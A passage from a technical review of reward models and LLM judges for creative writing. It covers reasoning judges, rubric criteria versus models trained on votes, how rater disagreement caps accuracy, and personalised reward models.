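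Li and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained two models to reproduce human critiques of chatbot responses. Accuracy on LitBench fell from 62.8% to 60.5% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 67.0% to 63.8% for the 12-billion-parameter model, although both improved by one or two points on LM Arena. The critiques weren't about fiction, which may explain part of the drop on LitBench.

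Reasoning doesn't always lower accuracy on Reddit stories. Wei and colleagues' reward model also writes a critique before its verdict, and it scored 80.7% on LitBench. In Fein and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning version improved to 74% as the models got larger, while the version that output only a letter barely improved. A much larger model might therefore be able to reason without losing accuracy.

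Fein and colleagues also checked which features of LLM judges' explanations went with correct verdicts. Judges were right 14.8% more often when they discussed the plot, while most other features made little difference. Thinking about plot may lead to better verdicts, but judges probably also mention plot more often when two stories clearly differ in it, and that difference would make the pair easier to judge.

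### LLM judges that reason

*Beyond Correctness* reports almost no correlation (0.08) between reasoning ability and accuracy among its 14 LLM judges. In English, the judges it classes as reasoning models average about 56% accuracy, and the others about 55%. But the grouping is doubtful because that second group includes DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, which both reason before answering. The judges also differ in size, developer and training, any of which could hide an effect of reasoning.

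Turning reasoning on and off in the same model is a better test. In the LongJudgeBench experiments, reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on creative writing by 2.3 points, less than the standard error. Reasoning may therefore have helped a little or not at all, but a benefit as large as RM-R1's apparent one is unlikely, at least for that model.

### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' reasons with people's to find out how often models pick the right response for bad reasons. GPT-5 split the human critiques in HelpSteer3, which Li and colleagues also used, into separate, concrete points. Each model then listed its five main reasons for preferring a response, and another language model checked how many of the human points these covered. Each reason could match only one point, so a vague remark couldn't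 get credit for several.

Even the best of 19 language models covered only about 40% of the points human annotators made. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the right response about equally often, but o3-mini covered almost 50% fewer of the points. In one example, a user wanted short advertisements for a product called Tips. The annotators objected that the losing response broke the length limit and never named the product. o3 identified both faults, while o3-mini praised the winning response's emoji and its heading for mentioning the limit.

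Wang and colleagues then trained reward models to give better reasons. The reward multiplies two numbers. One is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The other is average precision, which is higher when matching reasons come early in the model's list:

average precision = (sum of the precisions at each matching reason) / (number of human points)

The precision at the third reason, for example, is the share of the first three reasons that match a human point. If people made four points and only the model's first and third reasons match, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If only the fourth and fifth match, it is (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or 0.16. A model therefore scores highest when it puts the reasons that people gave at the top of its list. It also scores zero if its verdict is wrong.

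For a separate test on creative writing, three annotators compared each of 350 pairs of texts, and the researchers kept the 207 pairs on which the annotators agreed. The texts included popular science, film reviews, essays and fiction.

| Training | Human points covered, general tasks | Human points covered, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
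| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

Rewarding only the verdict made the reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Adding a reward for the reasons prevented this decline, but the resulting model scored only 1.4 points higher than the untrained model on creative writing, a difference that could easily be chance with 207 pairs. It gained 12 points on general tasks, so what it learned from critiques of chatbot responses carried over only weakly to creative writing.

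A language model trained with the improved reward model also scored higher on a set of creative-writing prompts, 69.1% compared with 62.0%. Wang and colleagues think this is because these prompts often contain constraints, such as word limits, that a careful judge would check. If so, the gain may come more from following instructions than from better prose.

The method also excludes some of the reasons people give, because its instructions for extracting human points keep only specific problems and discard subjective or vague comments. A similar filter for the creative-writing test removed a comment that the writing "flows naturally" because it gave no examples. Readers may well agree about which of two stories flows better, but a reward model can't learn this from a list that leaves such comments out.

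### Extending human critiques to other pairs

Li and colleagues tested this method on pairs of texts and found that it did no better on writing than rewarding verdicts alone. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because this method could use only the 12,000 training pairs that had human critiques, while the verdict-only method used all 60,000.

Their own method, EnGRICH, is meant to make those critiques useful for the other 48,000 pairs. The second model, which marks the reward model's critiques against a list of points, keeps learning throughout training. On pairs without human critiques, it earns a higher reward when critiques with correct verdicts score better against its list than critiques with wrong ones. If the reward model gets a pair wrong in all eight attempts, it tries again after seeing which points one of those attempts missed or got wrong, but it isn't told which response is better.

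The researchers removed parts one at a time from the 12-billion-parameter model to find out which mattered. The table also includes direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains on preferred and rejected outputs without marking critiques.

| Training | LitBench | LM Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Full EnGRICH method | 69.6% | 65.2% |
| Without extra attempts after failure | 69.2% | 64.2% |
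| Without marks for critiques | 67.2% | 62.1% |
| Marks and extra attempts only on pairs with human critiques | 66.6% | 61.4% |
| Second model stops learning early | 66.1% | 60.5% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 66.7% | 61.9% |
| DPO | 69.3% | 61.8% |

EnGRICH loses nearly all of its advantage over rewarding verdicts alone if critiques aren't marked, or if the marks aren't extended to the other pairs. The extra attempts make little difference. Feedback on the reasoning therefore seems to explain most of that advantage. But DPO does almost as well on LitBench without such feedback, so the benefit of critiques is clear only on LM Arena.

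Better reasoning also hasn't made up for having fewer examples of what readers like. Fein and colleagues' scalar model, trained on 43,827 LitBench pairs, scored 78% on the same test set, more than eight points above EnGRICH. Only 6,000 of EnGRICH's 60,000 training pairs came from LitBench. Training EnGRICH on all the LitBench pairs would show whether feedback on critiques still helps when votes are plentiful.

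### Rubrics and the votes of readers

A rubric states the criteria before the comparison, which can make a judge more consistent and its verdicts easier to check. In *RM-R1*, the reward model writes its own rubric. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes Rubric-ARM, which alternates between training one model to write a rubric for each prompt and training another to judge by it. Rubric-ARM scored 63.2% on the English pairs of WritingPreferenceBench, about the same as RM-Mistral-7B, which uses no rubric. The paper lists a second rubric-based model at 60.3%, but the average of that model's genre scores, weighted by number of pairs, is 58.3%.

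We can't tell from these scores whether rubrics are limited in general or these particular rubrics were poor. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how well the best possible set of criteria would do. Their dataset, CreativePreferences, has 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements in seven fields, including fiction, humour, journalism and mathematics. The judgements are votes, prizes, editors' acceptances and other decisions that people had already made for their own reasons.

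The researchers compared three kinds of model on 42 prediction tasks:

| Model | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Programs | Features that code can compute, such as length or paragraph structure |
| Rubrics | The programs, plus a language model's score for each written criterion |
| Full model | The text itself, usually with the criterion scores, and training on the actual outcomes |

The full model is a version of Llama 3.1 8B. Because it can learn from anything in the text, its lead over the rubric model estimates how much the criteria miss. Spangher and colleagues call this lead the articulability gap. They trained the full model both with and without the criterion scores and reported the better result, which may overstate the gap slightly.

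Four automatic methods proposed the criteria. One shows a language model stories with their votes and asks what separates the popular stories from the unpopular ones. For stories on r/WritingPrompts, the forum that LitBench also draws on, the most predictive criteria included deliberate contrasts of image and tone, sentences that read smoothly aloud, and small tensions that keep people reading.

AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen popular story above a randomly chosen unpopular one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The rubric model's AUC was 0.607 with 8 criteria and 0.665 with 144, and the researchers estimated that it would level off at 0.668. The full model reached 0.79.

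The full model also picked the winner from groups of stories that included one 6.1 percentage points more often than the rubric model did (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 10.7). When the two models chose different stories, the full model's choice was the winner 1.5 times as often as the rubric model's. A rubric would therefore have been a somewhat worse filter on this forum, but still a useful one.

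### Could better criteria close the gap?

The search might have missed some important criteria. To estimate how much these would add, Spangher and colleagues used capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose a biologist catches 100 fish in a pond, marks them and puts them back. If half of the next 100 fish caught have marks, the first catch was probably about half the population, so the pond holds about 200 fish.

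Repeated criteria play the role of marked fish. If most proposals in the latest round had already appeared in earlier ones, there are probably few left to find. Let G be the improvement in AUC from the latest round and μ the share of its proposals that were new. If each further round adds μ times as much as the one before, the total still to come is:

Gμ + Gμ² + Gμ³ + … = Gμ / (1 − μ)

For example, if the latest round added 0.004 and 40% of its proposals were new, the estimated gain from all future rounds together would be about 0.003. Spangher and colleagues checked the method at 30 early stopping points across seven searches, comparing each estimate with what the search later found. The actual gains never exceeded the estimates.

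The formula assumes that the search tends to find the most useful criteria first, so a rare but valuable one could make it inaccurate. It also covers only criteria these methods would eventually propose, and an experienced editor might suggest one that no language model would. The researchers reduced this risk by also drawing on 53,413 criteria that people had written, but they can't rule it out.

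They also tested other explanations. Changing how the criterion scores were combined did not affect accuracy. Using separate rubric models for different kinds of story didn't help either, with a gap of 0.126 compared with 0.124 for a single model. The gap also didn't seem to come from texts Llama had seen in its original training, because it was no larger for older texts than for newer ones in the tasks where the researchers could check.

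### Spurious cues in the full model

The full model may be ahead partly because it uses cues unrelated to quality. The time of day when a story appears can affect its votes, and a model might find traces of it in the text. First-person narration might predict votes only because it is common in popular genres. Spangher and colleagues searched for such cues and corrected for them, for example by comparing only stories with similar values of a cue or by subtracting its estimated effect from the model's score. Correcting for 70 cues lowered the full model's AUC by about 0.05, and they estimated that the AUC would eventually settle at 0.73.

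That correction greatly changes how much the criteria seem to miss. The researchers measure the share of predictable preference that a rubric captures as its AUC minus 0.5, divided by the full model's AUC minus 0.5. They report a share of only 57% for crowd-rated stories. That figure matches a calculation that uses the rubric model's AUC without spurious cues and the full model's AUC with them. The table shows how the share changes when both models have the same cues.

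| Comparison | Rubric model | Full model | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the full model uses spurious cues | 0.665 | 0.79 | 57% |
| Both use spurious cues | 0.69 | 0.79 | 66% |
| Neither uses spurious cues | 0.665 | 0.73 | 72% |

The last row is the best estimate of what criteria miss in the stories themselves. Its gap of 0.065 is about half the original, and correcting for cues that nobody has identified yet could reduce it further. The correction could also remove too much. If readers really prefer certain genres or longer stories, treating those features as spurious ignores part of their taste.

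### Is the rest of the gap tacit?

Spangher and colleagues connect the gap to tacit knowledge, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what people know but can't fully put into words. They don't claim to have measured tacit knowledge, only to have ruled out other explanations. Another plausible cause of the remaining gap is that the language model isn't very good at applying the criteria.

The researchers estimate that perfect wording would raise the rubric model's AUC by at most 0.05 in any task, and a perfect judge by at most 0.031. Neither improvement alone would close the 0.065 gap on r/WritingPrompts, though the two maximums together would exceed it. The researchers estimate that the full model would still be ahead in every task.

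However, these estimates extrapolate from the models tested, and results from LitBench suggest that a stronger judge could help more. When judging Reddit stories, Gemma 3 12B agreed with the votes 65.7% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 73.1%. Spangher and colleagues also used a judge from the Gemma family. LitBench uses different pairs and a different measure, so the seven-point difference can't be added to the rubric model's AUC, but it is large enough to make the 0.031 limit doubtful. A direct test would be to have Claude or a newer model score the same stories on the same 144 criteria.

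Two annotators also read texts from several fields that the full model rated much higher than the rubric model did. These texts most often had clear writing, a twist or an original idea in common. People can name all of these qualities, even if they find them hard to define precisely. Twists were also common in the winning stories that Fein and colleagues read. If a rubric includes twists and the judge fails to recognise a good one, the cause is the judge's poor reading rather than any difficulty in putting the quality into words.

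Originality is different because it depends on what else readers have seen. The full model learned from tens of thousands of stories on the forum, so it could tell a fresh idea from a tired one. A judge that reads one story at a time doesn't have that information, even with a well-worded criterion. Giving it similar stories for comparison might help, and nobody would have to explain their taste.

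The two models also preferred different AI-written stories. Across 7,236 stories, the rubric model favoured rising action, payoff and dialogue, while the full model favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. Among 22 stories written for a prompt about a necromancer, the rubric model's top story was a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue, and the full model's was a first-person account with no dialogue. Each model ranked the other's top story about tenth. No readers rated these stories, so it isn't clear which model judged them better. Two of the criteria were about voice, so a lack of criteria for voice doesn't explain the rubric model's choice.

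### Expert selections and jokes

The articulability gap for fiction disappeared for best-of lists, which editors or other experts compile. The rubric model predicted which stories made the lists as well as the full model did. Across all fields, gaps tended to be largest for community votes and smallest for expert selections. They also tended to grow with the number of people involved in each decision (correlation 0.46 over 28 tasks). Spangher and colleagues interpret this as a sign that large groups develop shared tastes that nobody has written down.

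But votes also reflect exposure and luck, and the corrections may not have fully removed their influence. The lack of a gap for expert lists shows only that the full model predicted them no better than the criteria did, and both may still predict them poorly. Expert selections were often the hardest outcomes to predict. But the researchers found almost no correlation between predictability and the relative size of the gap, so weak prediction is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The pattern also fits the imitation experiment, in which expert writers could usually point to the lines behind their choices.

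Humour was easier to put into words than the researchers expected. On the forum r/Jokes, explicit criteria captured about 85% of the predictable preference. One of the two strongest criteria, misdirection followed by a reveal, describes how a lot of jokes work. The other, how likely a joke is to go viral, comes close to asking the judge to predict the votes, which a language model may be able to do without being able to explain what makes a joke funny.

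## Does disagreement among raters cap accuracy?

Disagreement among raters caps a reward model's accuracy, but the cap is usually higher than the rate at which raters agree. The cap also depends on how researchers turn raters' opinions into labels. Disagreement can't explain why many reward models score close to 50% on writing benchmarks, because others have scored around 80% on some of the same benchmarks. The cap matters most when the aim is to predict one ordinary reader's choice.

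### How disagreement limits accuracy

Suppose that a share p of raters prefers text A in a pair, and that the label comes from one rater chosen at random. A reward model that gives everyone the same answer does best by picking the majority's text, which is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). The accuracy ceiling is the average over all pairs:

ceiling = mean of max(p, 1 − p)

Rater agreement is the probability that two raters choose the same text. Both choose A with probability p², and both choose B with probability (1 − p)²:

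agreement = mean of p² + (1 − p)²

If 75% of raters prefer the same response in every pair, two raters agree 62.5% of the time, but a perfect model matches a single rater 75% of the time. Two raters agree less often because either one may prefer the minority choice, while the model always picks the majority choice.

To relate the two quantities in general, let d be the gap between the two shares, which is 0.5 for a 75/25 split. Then max(p, 1 − p) equals (1 + d)/2, and p² + (1 − p)² equals (1 + d²)/2. Since d lies between 0 and 1, d² is never larger than d, so the ceiling is never below agreement. The mean of d also can't exceed the square root of the mean of d², which gives an upper limit. Writing a for agreement:

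a ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The accuracy ceiling equals the agreement rate only when raters are either unanimous or evenly split on each pair. For a given agreement rate, the ceiling is highest when raters split in the same proportion on every pair. With 62.5% agreement, the ceiling could therefore be anywhere from 62.5% to 75%.

Combining several raters' votes into one label raises the ceiling on accuracy. If each rater chooses A with probability p = 0.75, at least two of three raters choose A with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), so the ceiling is 84.4% when the label is the majority vote of three raters. With 25 raters, it is over 99%.

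Dropping contested pairs also raises the ceiling. If researchers keep only the pairs on which all three raters agree, 44% of the pairs remain and the ceiling on them is 96%. But the readers' tastes haven't changed, so a new reader would still side with the model only 75% of the time.

WritingPreferenceBench and LitBench both leave out close pairs, so their ceilings are higher than they would be for unfiltered texts. The exact ceilings are unknown, but the best scores give a rough minimum, because a model can beat the ceiling only by luck. In *Beyond Correctness*, the best reward model scored 81.8% on WritingPreferenceBench's English pairs, so the ceiling there is probably at least 80%, unless position bias inflated the score. On LitBench, a scalar model, which has no position bias, reached 78%. The smaller Skywork model scored 53.1% on the English pairs, so it has a lot of room to improve.

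### Agreement rates and what they imply

Data on summaries show that accuracy can exceed the rate at which two raters agree. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) describes an earlier collection of 64,832 judgements of pairs of summaries. The researchers who built the collection agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, in which one model had written both summaries, and about 80% of the time on the easiest. Annotators agreed 72% of the time overall, and 77% when a majority vote of three replaced a single annotator. If three people's votes can predict another person's choice 77% of the time, the ceiling on accuracy must be at least 77%. By the formula above, it is at most 83%.

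Some papers nevertheless treat agreement as the limit. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper calls this figure a practical upper bound and concludes that its model, at 65.7%, has closed most of the gap. But a model's maximum accuracy could be as high as 83% when measured against one expert's judgments, and as high as 92% against the majority of three. The model's score covers about 73% of the distance from guessing to 71.4%, but about 37% of the distance to 92%.

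Estimates of human accuracy can also be too high. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), panels of five professional designers compared AI-generated graphic designs. The paper reports that a single designer matches the majority of the other four 74.1% of the time. But its formula calculates the share of all five who chose the more popular design, so each designer's own vote counts towards the majority and raises the score. Five people choosing by coin toss would score 69% by this formula.

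The published vote splits allow a corrected estimate. The designers split 5–0 on 17.3% of the pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%. A designer therefore agrees with the majority of the other four 60% of the time, counting a tie as half right. Two designers agree 57.6% of the time, so a model could match one new designer's choices at most 69% of the time. If the label is the panel's majority, the ceiling could be as high as 83%. The 74.1% figure, which counts each designer's own vote in the majority, isn't the right limit in either case. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model that scored 61.1%, compared with 54.3% for the best existing model.

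The table applies the formula to several groups of raters. The first four rows use the experiment in which writers and AI models imitated famous authors. Agreement in these rows is estimated from kappa and how often each group chose the AI passage. The fifth row uses *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, in which all three annotators agreed on 207 of 350 pairs of creative texts. If each annotator had to choose one text, any two annotators agreed about 73% of the time on average.

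| Raters and texts | Agreement | Ceiling against one rater |
|---|---|---|
| Expert writers, prompted AI and human passages | 77% | 77–87% |
| General readers, the same kind of passages | 55% | 55–66% |
| Expert writers, fine-tuned AI and human passages | 84% | 84–91% |
| General readers, the same kind of passages | 63% | 63–76% |
| Three annotators, creative writing | 73% | 73–84% |
| Annotators, summaries | 72% | 77–83% |
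| Experts, research reports | 71% | 71–83% |
| Professional designers, graphic designs | 58% | 58–69% |

The cap is lowest for general readers. On the prompted passages, a perfect model would match one general reader at most 66% of the time, but it could match an expert at least 77% of the time. Agreement also depends on the choice of pairs, so these figures don't show which group has more similar tastes. In the summary judgements, for example, the same researchers agreed 65% of the time on some pairs and 80% on others.

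### When the readers have different tastes

A reward model trained on one group faces a further limit when researchers test it on another. Suppose it has learned group A's majority choice on every pair. Group B's majority is opposite on a share q of the pairs, and on each pair a share s of group B supports its own majority. Then the model's highest accuracy against one member of group B is:

limit = (1 − q)s + q(1 − s)

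If s is 80% and q is 20%, the limit is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. A model trained on group B could reach 80%, so training on group A instead lowers the limit by 12 points. More data from group A wouldn't close that gap. If the model trained on group A were scored against the majority choice of a large sample from group B, its limit would be 80%.

The imitation experiment suggests how large q can be. Experts preferred the human passage by majority vote in 82.7% of the prompted pairs, and general readers did in 44.0%, so the two majorities must have differed on at least 38.7% of the pairs. A perfect model of the experts' choices could therefore match the general readers' majority on at most 61.3%. It would agree with a single general reader about 54% of the time if opinion were equally strong on every pair.

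WQRM, the reward model trained on professional edits, scored 51.0% on LM Arena votes. The texts and raters differed, so the same calculation doesn't apply directly. But the result shows that a model can score near 50% with one group of readers even if it has learned another group's taste very well.

After fine-tuning, experts preferred the AI passage in 62.2% of pairs and general readers preferred it in 68.9%. The majorities of the two groups must therefore have disagreed on at least 6.7% of pairs. The true figure could be much higher, because two groups can choose the AI passage equally often but in different pairs. Researchers need both groups' votes on each pair to measure transfer between them properly.

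### Is there a 70% limit on subjective tasks?

In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that reward models can't get past about 70% on subjective tasks. They selected 10,794 comparisons from LM Arena that were creative or practical and didn't depend on technical accuracy, about 18% of which were creative writing. Seven reward models scored between 60.0% and 68.7% on the test comparisons, although their scores on RewardBench 2 ranged from 59.0% to 84.1%.

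Jia and colleagues note that annotators in other studies agreed 70% to 80% of the time, and they conclude that preferences on subjective tasks split roughly 70/30. These figures are inconsistent, because if raters split 70/30 on every pair, two raters would agree only 58% of the time. Agreement of 70% to 80% implies a ceiling on accuracy between 70% and 89%.

The best of the seven scores isn't an upper limit on accuracy either. The highest-scoring model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, got 67.9% on one test set and 69.4% on the other, each with a standard error of about 1.5 points. An earlier Skywork model of the same size averaged 62.1%, so performance was still improving at the time of the test. Newer models may already score above 70% on these votes.

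Scores on other writing benchmarks rule out a general limit of 70%. Wei and colleagues' model, for example, reached 80.7% on LitBench. But those labels combine several opinions and leave out close pairs. An LM Arena label is one user's vote, so about 70% could still be the ceiling for LM Arena. To find out, researchers would need several people to vote on each pair.

Two annotators reviewed 50 of the LM Arena comparisons and found both responses acceptable in more than 92% of them. Readers may find two stories acceptable and still nearly all prefer the same one, so this result doesn't show that the choices were arbitrary.

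### Pairs that 25 people judged

Most preference datasets have too few raters per pair of responses to show how opinion divides. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs, with ten pairs for each of 50 open-ended prompts. The prompts came from real chatbot conversations and included requests for a motto for a social media page and a metaphor about time. Raters could express a strong or weak preference for either response.

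The researchers tested six reward models that ranked high on RewardBench. For each pair, they compared the difference between a reward model's two scores with the raters' average preference. They then repeated this on the pairs the raters disagreed on most. The table gives the correlations for five of the reward models and for GPT-4o as an LLM judge.

| Model | All 500 pairs | The 325 most disputed pairs |
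|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 reward model, 8B | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Nemotron reward model, 70B | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, version 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o as an LLM judge | 0.24 | 0.03 |

Most of these models already predicted average opinion poorly, and several were almost useless on the disputed pairs. The Tulu model did best on those pairs, although it had the lowest RewardBench 2 score of the seven models Jia and colleagues tested. This is further evidence that correctness benchmarks are a poor way to choose a reward model for open-ended requests.

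Jiang and colleagues attribute the drop to training data in which annotators mostly agreed. But part of it would occur with any model, because the raters' average on disputed pairs is always close to neutral. That leaves little variation to predict, and much of that variation is sampling error. If opinion on a pair is really 50/50, the share of 25 raters who prefer one response has a standard error of 10 percentage points. A better test would measure how well 12 of the raters predict the average of the other 13 on the disputed pairs, then compare the reward models with that result.

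The researchers also scored responses by their perplexity under 56 ordinary language models, and this simpler method did better than the reward models. Scores from one of them, a 70-billion-parameter Tulu model, had a correlation of 0.46 with the raters' preferences on all pairs and 0.32 on the disputed ones. If more predictable responses got higher scores, this result fits the theory that raters favour typical text.

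The study is better known for finding that different language models write very similar responses. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes that finding, partly because the study had no suitable baseline for similarity. The reanalysis doesn't cover the reward models, but the missing comparison between groups of raters is a similar problem.

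The 25 votes per pair could also give a direct estimate of the accuracy ceiling, but averaging the majority's share would overstate it. If every rater chose at random, the larger side would still get about 58% of the 25 votes on average. Finding the majority's choice among some raters and testing it on the others would avoid this error.

### Noise or different tastes?

A model can exceed the accuracy ceiling for predicting a random rater if it knows who the rater is. How much this helps depends on why raters disagree. Suppose 75% of votes on each pair go to the same text. If each rater has firm preferences and a quarter of them hold the minority view on any given pair, a model that knew every rater's taste could reach 100%. If instead every rater has a 75% chance of picking the more popular text each time they vote, knowing the rater doesn't help and the ceiling stays at 75%.

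Asking readers to judge the same pairs again would separate these cases. The earlier formula also works for one person if a is how often that person repeats a choice. If a reader repeats 85% of choices, the ceiling on accuracy for that reader is between 85% and 92%. The two sessions should be far enough apart that the reader has forgotten the first answers.

Zhu and colleagues tried to answer this question for graphic design without repeated judgements by looking for cycles, in which most designers prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. Random rankings would produce a cycle for about 21% of prompts, but the actual rate was 6% to 15%, depending on the criterion. They conclude that the designers share a weak common taste with individual noise, and that the data rule out opposing camps.

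But raters with opposing tastes don't have to produce cycles. If three designers rank four images A, B, C, D and the other two rank them D, C, B, A, the majority always follows the first order, so there is no cycle. The low rate of cycles therefore fits either explanation. In each of the two panels, one designer tended to disagree most with the others across several criteria. This suggests that some of the disagreement is stable, although the cause could be less careful rating rather than different taste.

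### Reward models that users can customise

Jia and colleagues built reward models that take a prompt, two responses and a written list of a user's preferences, such as detailed analysis, short answers or an inspiring tone. Their 4-billion-parameter model averaged about 95% accuracy, compared with about 84% for GPT-4.1 as a judge given the same lists.

The 95% figure measures how well the model applies stated criteria, not how often it predicts real people's choices. GPT-4o read both responses and then wrote two lists, one of reasons to prefer the first and one of reasons to prefer the second. The reward model had to work out which response a list described. In four of the five test sets behind each average, the correct answer was the response that the real user had rejected. The test therefore doesn't show whether the criteria describe anyone's taste. A more realistic test would ask readers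 to write down their preferences first and then choose between unfamiliar stories.

The model does follow its instructions. When it ranked 12 language models, DeepSeek-R1 came first for detail and last for conciseness, while the reverse was true of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model averaged 95% when it read both responses together, but a version that scored each response separately averaged only about 71%. Some preferences, such as "more detailed", may be easier to apply when both texts are visible.

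Stated criteria may capture only part of a reader's taste. On Reddit stories, a model with 144 explicit criteria missed part of what a model trained directly on votes could predict. A personal reward model could learn from a reader's past choices, but it would need many of them. LitBench has more than 40,000 training pairs, and few readers will compare even a few hundred. Training a shared model on many readers and adjusting it slightly for each person could get around this.

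### Predicting how opinion divides

A reward model can also predict what share of readers would prefer each text. This doesn't raise the maximum accuracy for picking a winner, but it shows developers how divided readers are. For example, 60% of readers might slightly prefer one story, while the other 40% strongly prefer a second. A model trained only on majority choices would learn to score the first story higher, but a developer who wants distinctive fiction might choose the second.

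*Diverging Preferences* (2024) tests reward models that predict both an average score and a spread for each response. When the spreads are larger, the same lead in average score implies a smaller majority. If the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, a lead of 0.5 implies that 88% of readers prefer the higher-scoring response when each spread is 0.3, but only 64% when each spread is 1. The paper compares these models with single-score ones on two general preference datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, measuring how accurately they pick the preferred response and how well they detect pairs that divided annotators.

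A single-score model can treat a small gap between two scores as a sign that readers disagree. But two dull stories that nobody feels strongly about can have the same small gap as two unusual stories that divide readers. Readers can also disagree about a pair when one text scores much higher on average, and the gap won't show it.

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, keep one score per response and change the training loss instead. They ask a language model, Llama 3 70B, to choose between the two responses ten times and turn the votes into a margin m:

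m = |votes for the first response − 5| / 5

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

A 5–5 split gives a margin of 0, which leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged. A 9–1 split gives a margin of 0.8. If the chosen response already scores 1 point higher than the other, the strength of the correction is 0.27 without a margin and 0.45 with a margin of 0.8. Training therefore pushes the scores further apart on pairs where more of the ten votes agree.

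The researchers tested this on 150 pairs from six general datasets. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. On the 106 pairs whose prompts had several good answers, the correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626. On the 44 with a single correct answer, it barely changed, from 0.802 to 0.799. The largest gains were on datasets the model hadn't trained on, where the overall correlation rose from 0.377 to 0.488.

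These are modest gains on a small test. The annotators were also guessing how other people would vote, and the margins came from one language model's repeated answers. A language model may choose a polished cliché 10 times out of 10 when real readers are divided, and the resulting margin would train the reward model to favor the cliché too strongly. Padmakumar and colleagues would prefer real votes from several people but consider them too expensive to collect for existing datasets. The 25 votes per pair in *Artificial Hivemind* would make a good test of whether synthetic margins resemble human disagreement.

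Where real votes exist, training on the share of votes is more direct. If three of five raters prefer a text, the model learns to predict 60% instead of treating that text as the certain winner. Zhu and colleagues trained their design model this way and gave more weight to pairs with stronger agreement. They didn't report a version trained only on which text won, so the benefit of using vote shares is unclear.

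Contested pairs can also be useful for training. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models on 2,000 summary pairs each. They trained one on the pairs with the most agreement among raters, one on the pairs with the least, one on pairs with a spread of agreement levels, and one on a random sample. The model trained on the spread was the most accurate on the 1,267 test pairs, and the model trained on the pairs with the least agreement was the worst.

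The models also learned different qualities. The model trained on pairs with a spread of agreement levels tracked expert ratings of coherence better than the one trained on strong agreement (rank correlation of 0.54 versus 0.35), but tracked ratings of factual consistency worse (0.35 versus 0.75). Models may learn to notice clear faults from pairs that everyone agrees on, and subtler qualities such as structure from contested pairs. If the same is true of fiction, a dataset that keeps only decisive wins could leave out some of the most useful examples.

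### Could personal reward models narrow taste?

Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that combining everyone's preferences into one reward may be a mistake, and that serving individuals or communities is a promising alternative. A shared model tends to favour what most readers like, so it can rank a story low even if a large minority would love it. Personal models could serve those readers better.

The main objection is that past choices are a poor guide to what someone could come to enjoy. A model trained on the choices of a reader who likes vampire romances would score new ones highly, so the reader would see more of them. Their later choices would then seem to confirm the preference, even if they would have liked something else just as much. The model would be highly accurate on the stories it selected but would have little evidence about any others.

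This objection is weaker when the reader already wants something familiar. Some WildChat users asked for almost the same story dozens of times, and refusing to write it would not obviously serve them better. A personal model could also include some unfamiliar stories in each selection, which would give the reader more variety and the model better data. To measure narrowing, researchers could assign readers to personal or shared selections for several months, then ask both groups to rate the same unfamiliar stories.

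A writer who uses a personal reward model to judge drafts also risks flattery, because the model would give high scores to whatever that writer already likes, including bad habits. The writers who edited AI paragraphs for WQRM's training data often disagreed about which phrases needed correction, so a model fitted to one editor would miss faults that others noticed. For feedback on drafts, a model of the intended readers would be more useful than a model of the writer. Written criteria have the advantage that the writer can see which preferences affect the score and change them.

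## What happens to the prose when a model is trained on these rewards?

Training a language model on a writing reward can noticeably improve its stories. In two experiments, people preferred the trained model's stories to the untrained model's a little over 70% of the time. But reward scores can keep rising after the stories have stopped improving, and the stories often become more alike. Using the reward only to choose among finished drafts avoids these problems, though the result can't be better than the best draft.

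### Choosing among drafts

The gain from best-of-n selection depends on the number of drafts and on how well the reward model ranks them. Suppose that quality and score both follow a bell curve across a model's drafts for one prompt, with a correlation of ρ between them. On average, the selected draft is then better than a random one by:

gain = ρ × m(n) standard deviations

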